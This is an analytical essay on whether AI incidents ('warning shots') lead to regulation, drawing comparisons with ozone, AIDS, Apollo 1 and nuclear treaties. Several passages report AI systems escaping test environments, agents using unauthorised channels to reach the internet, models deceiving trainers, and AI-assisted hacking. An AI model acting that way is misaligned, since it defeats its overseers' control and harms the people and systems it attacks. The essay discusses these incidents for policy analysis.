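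Optimists also point out that a rule would have to bind only the few companies that build frontier models, and that some of those companies want rules. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) uses the replacement of CFCs as a precedent for a moratorium on the most advanced AI, which would let most AI development continue as before. The United States and a small group of other countries would impose the moratorium at home first, and their national bans could then become the basis of a treaty.

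The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks the main obstacle to strong AI rules in America is the president's veto. Overriding it takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. From January the Democrats will have 56 senators and, by Lau and colleagues' count, at least 259 representatives. Even if every Democrat agreed, an override would need 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin doubts that so many would support strong rules today, but guesses that another event as shocking as the July attack could change their minds. He says willingness to act could soon be 10 or 100 times greater, so people should draft good laws now.

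Nobody can verify those multiples in advance, but the advice doesn't depend on them. In September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that Congress had essentially run out of time to act before the midterms. The election then gave supporters of regulation another chance, and they will achieve more with it if they have a bill ready, as the sponsors of the oil-spill law did in 1989.

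European opponents of genetically modified crops had been organising since the 1980s, so they could make full use of a series of food scares and controversies in the late 1990s. The European Union then stopped approving new modified crops for about six years, although nobody had shown that the crops had made anyone ill. The case is good evidence that an organised movement can use public alarm to halt a technology, even when the halt may not protect anybody.

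### How an alarm can go to waste

Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, wants a halt to frontier AI development but thinks it is a mistake to wait for a disaster to prompt one. In *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, she argues that an event works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and can see what to do next. She imagines an AI system that runs intensive care machines and kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and a family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have stopped following the story.

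Her real examples are about experts. AI safety researchers used to say that catching a model deceiving its trainers would be a reason to stop. When an Anthropic experiment produced something close to that, they argued about whether it counted.

Some readers replied that Elmore had attacked a weak version of the idea. They said that political scientists already study "focusing events", and that a sensible campaigner would have proposals and government contacts ready so that a disaster could be used as an opportunity. Elmore answered that she agreed with the suggestions but had never heard anyone in AI safety put it that way. The two sides therefore disagree less about what to do than her title implies. Another reader cited the pseudonymous writer Gwern. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, Gwern had argued that an event is a warning shot only if people conclude that it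 is, so one person can take as a warning what another takes as a joke.

Events in the months before July 2026 support Elmore. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* lists incidents that policymakers mostly ignored. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an attacker used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records, including those of domestic violence victims. In April, Anthropic revealed that its Mythos Preview model had broken out of a test environment and posted on public web pages, which nobody had asked it to do.

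The Mexican attack probably harmed more people than the July attack on Hugging Face. Digital Spirits suspects that the July attack got more attention partly because OpenAI said it mattered. Anthropic had described the Mythos escape deep inside a 244-page document, and little-known security firms had reported the details from Mexico. If this is right, AI companies have a lot of influence over which incidents become warnings. But the July attack was also a different kind of attack, because no human attacker was directing the agents. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called it the first publicly known attack of its type.

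Experts still disagreed about how much the July attack meant. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, distinguishes an AI that misbehaves, as in July, from a "rogue AI" that has left its servers and is evading human control. Someone who accepts this distinction can reasonably respond to the attack by improving only test security.

Even a much worse event might not settle the argument. The forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked sceptics of AI risk what would change their minds. The sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 0.1%. They would raise this to 1% if evaluators found an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but only to 0.25% if AI incidents killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. They may have assumed that such incidents would provoke a strong response, making a later catastrophe less likely.

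*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay that favours an immediate halt, gives eight criteria for an effective warning. The event must be likely, early enough to act on, visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and a suitable policy must already exist. If an event had an independent 70% chance of meeting each criterion, its chance of meeting all eight would be about 6%.

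The essay's examples make some of the criteria convincing. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but hardly anyone outside the security field remembers it. The 2021 attack on an American fuel pipeline was technically simpler and damaged no equipment, yet it caused queues at petrol stations and prompted a White House response. An AI-assisted pandemic would be visceral enough, but investigators still cannot agree on where COVID-19 came from, and proving that a chatbot had helped cause a pandemic would be even harder. Governments might also respond by using more AI to develop vaccines.

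The essay's criteria are probably too strict, though. The July attack didn't interrupt any service that ordinary people use, but it led to bills and a pause in training at OpenAI. A response also counts as a failure under these criteria if it makes society more resilient without slowing AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict AI, would call that a success.

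An alarming event can even speed up the thing people fear. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the US government tripled the National Science Foundation's budget within two years and entered a space race. A military that saw one AI-programmed drone defeat ten ordinary ones would probably want more AI.

### The case against any precedent

*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI differs from earlier hazards because engineers cannot trace an AI's behaviour to a faulty part, and because a superintelligence would leave nobody able to learn from the first disaster. If a weaker system causes an accident, companies can blame its weakness and say that a smarter model would be safer.

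Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI development with NASA's response to the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts on the ground in 1967. NASA's engineers identified the probable causes, including damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe and a cabin full of pure oxygen. They rebuilt the spacecraft, and six of the next seven attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside the model.

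This is only partly true of the July attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models communicated through unauthorised channels and exploited flaws in shared infrastructure to reach the internet. Engineers can close those routes, much as NASA replaced its wiring, but explaining why the models used them is much harder.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that AI develops faster than the problems climate treaties deal with, involves a wider variety of organisations and gives countries a more immediate competitive advantage. AI also offers the hope of curing diseases, which CFCs did not. Rethink Priorities says that people who learn about AI's dangers may also learn about its benefits and decide that the risk is worth taking.

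These differences weaken any prediction from past cases, including pessimistic ones. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on COVID-19, which did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. They also mention that officials who already wanted to remove Iraq's government used the September 11 attacks as an opportunity to go to war. They think politicians might similarly use a small AI disaster to ban superintelligence. That is possible, but the Iraq War is also a standard example of misdirected effort.

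Parts of the AI problem may resemble past hazards even if the problem as a whole does not. Five questions account for much of the disagreement, and past cases offer some evidence on each.

### Can demand produce a remedy?

The ozone treaty gave companies a reason to develop molecules chemists already knew into cheap, safe substitutes for CFCs. A legal duty could similarly make AI companies isolate their tests properly, which security engineers already know how to do.

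No comparable starting point exists for controlling a system much more capable than its overseers. This problem is closer to AIDS in 1987, when activists could speed up trials but could not make a weak drug work. Public demand could still help by bringing in money for basic research, as it did for AIDS, but results might take many years.

A moratorium avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require a technical solution, but it would leave customers without an obvious substitute. Refrigerators that used a new gas still kept food cold. A company that has to use less capable AI loses some of what it was paying for, so it has more reason to resist than refrigerator makers did.

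### Can people agree on a remedy without agreeing on the odds?

Negotiators agreed to limit CFCs while scientists were still producing conflicting forecasts of the damage. For AI, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) suggests starting with rules that produce better evidence, and discusses 15 regulatory goals for identifying and studying risks. It warns that defenders of tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. A rule that requires companies to reveal evidence is harder to oppose on those grounds, and a government can repeal it if the danger turns out to be small.

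The comparison with ozone fails for more drastic measures. Suppose a pause would reduce the chance of human extinction by a hundredth of its current value, but delay medicines that would have saved one million lives. With eight billion people alive, someone who puts the chance of extinction at 3% would expect the pause to save 2.4 million lives and would support it. Someone who puts it at 0.38% would expect the pause to save about 300,000 and would oppose it. Both could support incident reporting, which delays no medicines. Agreement on modest rules is therefore plausible now, but agreement on a pause probably requires estimates of the danger to converge.

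### Who will still care when the news moves on?

AIDS activists kept up the pressure because many of them would die without better drugs. Campaigners against catastrophic AI risk have no such personal deadline, and most of the people they hope to protect don't see themselves as potential victims. In this respect, the campaigners are more like advocates of pandemic preparedness, who lost the public's attention once vaccines arrived.

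They do have more money than those advocates, and more news to work with, since a more powerful model comes out every few months. But people can get used to repeated incidents. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude to automate 80% to 90% of the work in several attacks, and Digital Spirits says the urgency was gone within a month.

A permanent committee in Congress would give campaigners a place to take their concerns between incidents. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their authority.

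### Would anyone catch a cheat?

Scientists can detect illegal CFC production by sampling the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. An AI training run leaves no such trace in the atmosphere. Governments can track chips and look for large data centres, but they cannot tell from this what a company is training or how carefully it is testing the result.

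Researchers often look to nuclear inspections as a model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews this work and its critics, who point to the International Atomic Energy Agency's past trouble with enforcement and to the large role of private companies in AI. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) also draws lessons from security agreements. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons is a discouraging precedent. It had no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it but secretly built a huge weapons programme.

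The United States and China have not got as far as inspections. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they agreed in September to begin talks by November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* says the talks aim to share good practice in testing models and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the two presidents also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but did not put this in writing.

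Checks inside one country should be easier. A House bill from November would give the National Security Agency 30 days, or 60 if necessary, to examine a powerful model before its release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill's sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, thinks outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. But the bill would let a company release its model if the government missed the deadline, and a check before release would have come too late to prevent the July attack. Hugging Face disclosed that attack five days before OpenAI did. Although a victim may notice a break-in, outsiders are unlikely to notice a dangerous experiment that stays inside a company.

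### Can safety research use more money?

Alzheimer's research struggled to absorb a sudden increase in funding. COVID-19 vaccine programs used far more money productively, but most of it bought doses. AI safety research probably lies between the two. It can spend money on computing immediately, but its few hundred technical researchers cannot quickly train or supervise thousands more.

Governance organizations can spend money faster, since a campaign group can hire lawyers and buy advertisements within weeks. If the trends from 2022 to 2025 continued, about 1,000 people would be doing technical safety research at the end of 2027, and about 1,700 would be doing governance and other non-technical work.

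AI could change this by doing the research itself, so that money for computing would replace years of training researchers. Ajeya Cotra, who used to award grants for technical safety research and now works at METR, told Wiblin she agrees that people have often used a technology to solve the problems it created, but expects AI to be a much harder case. One difficulty is that researchers would have to trust safety work done by the kind of system whose safety is in doubt.

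### Evidence to look for by the end of 2027

| Question | Would favour the optimists | Would favour the pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| Can demand produce a remedy? | Companies face binding safety tests, and outside testers confirm new methods that also work on the next generation of models | Companies spend heavily to meet the tests, but their newest models still escape or deceive testers |
| Can people agree on a remedy but not the odds? | Congress passes audits and incident reporting with votes from members who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe | Such bills fail because members cannot agree how large the danger is |
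| Who will still care? | Six months after the last major incident, Congress is still working on catastrophic risk and campaigners have found large donors outside AI | Hearings stop, and donors and legislators move on to data centres or children's safety |
| Would anyone catch a cheat? | Inspectors find a serious breach that a company had hidden, and the company has to stop | The public again learns of a breach from its victim |
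| Can safety research use more money? | Well over 1,000 people do technical research, and independent teams reproduce their main results | Funding rises sharply, but the number of researchers follows the old trend or grows mainly through relabelling |

Some of these tests may never take place. If Congress passes no binding rule, for example, events in 2027 will show little about whether demand can produce a remedy. No result in the table could settle whether AI allows a second chance, either. Optimists expect engineers to contain another year of incidents, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same while the models are too weak to escape.
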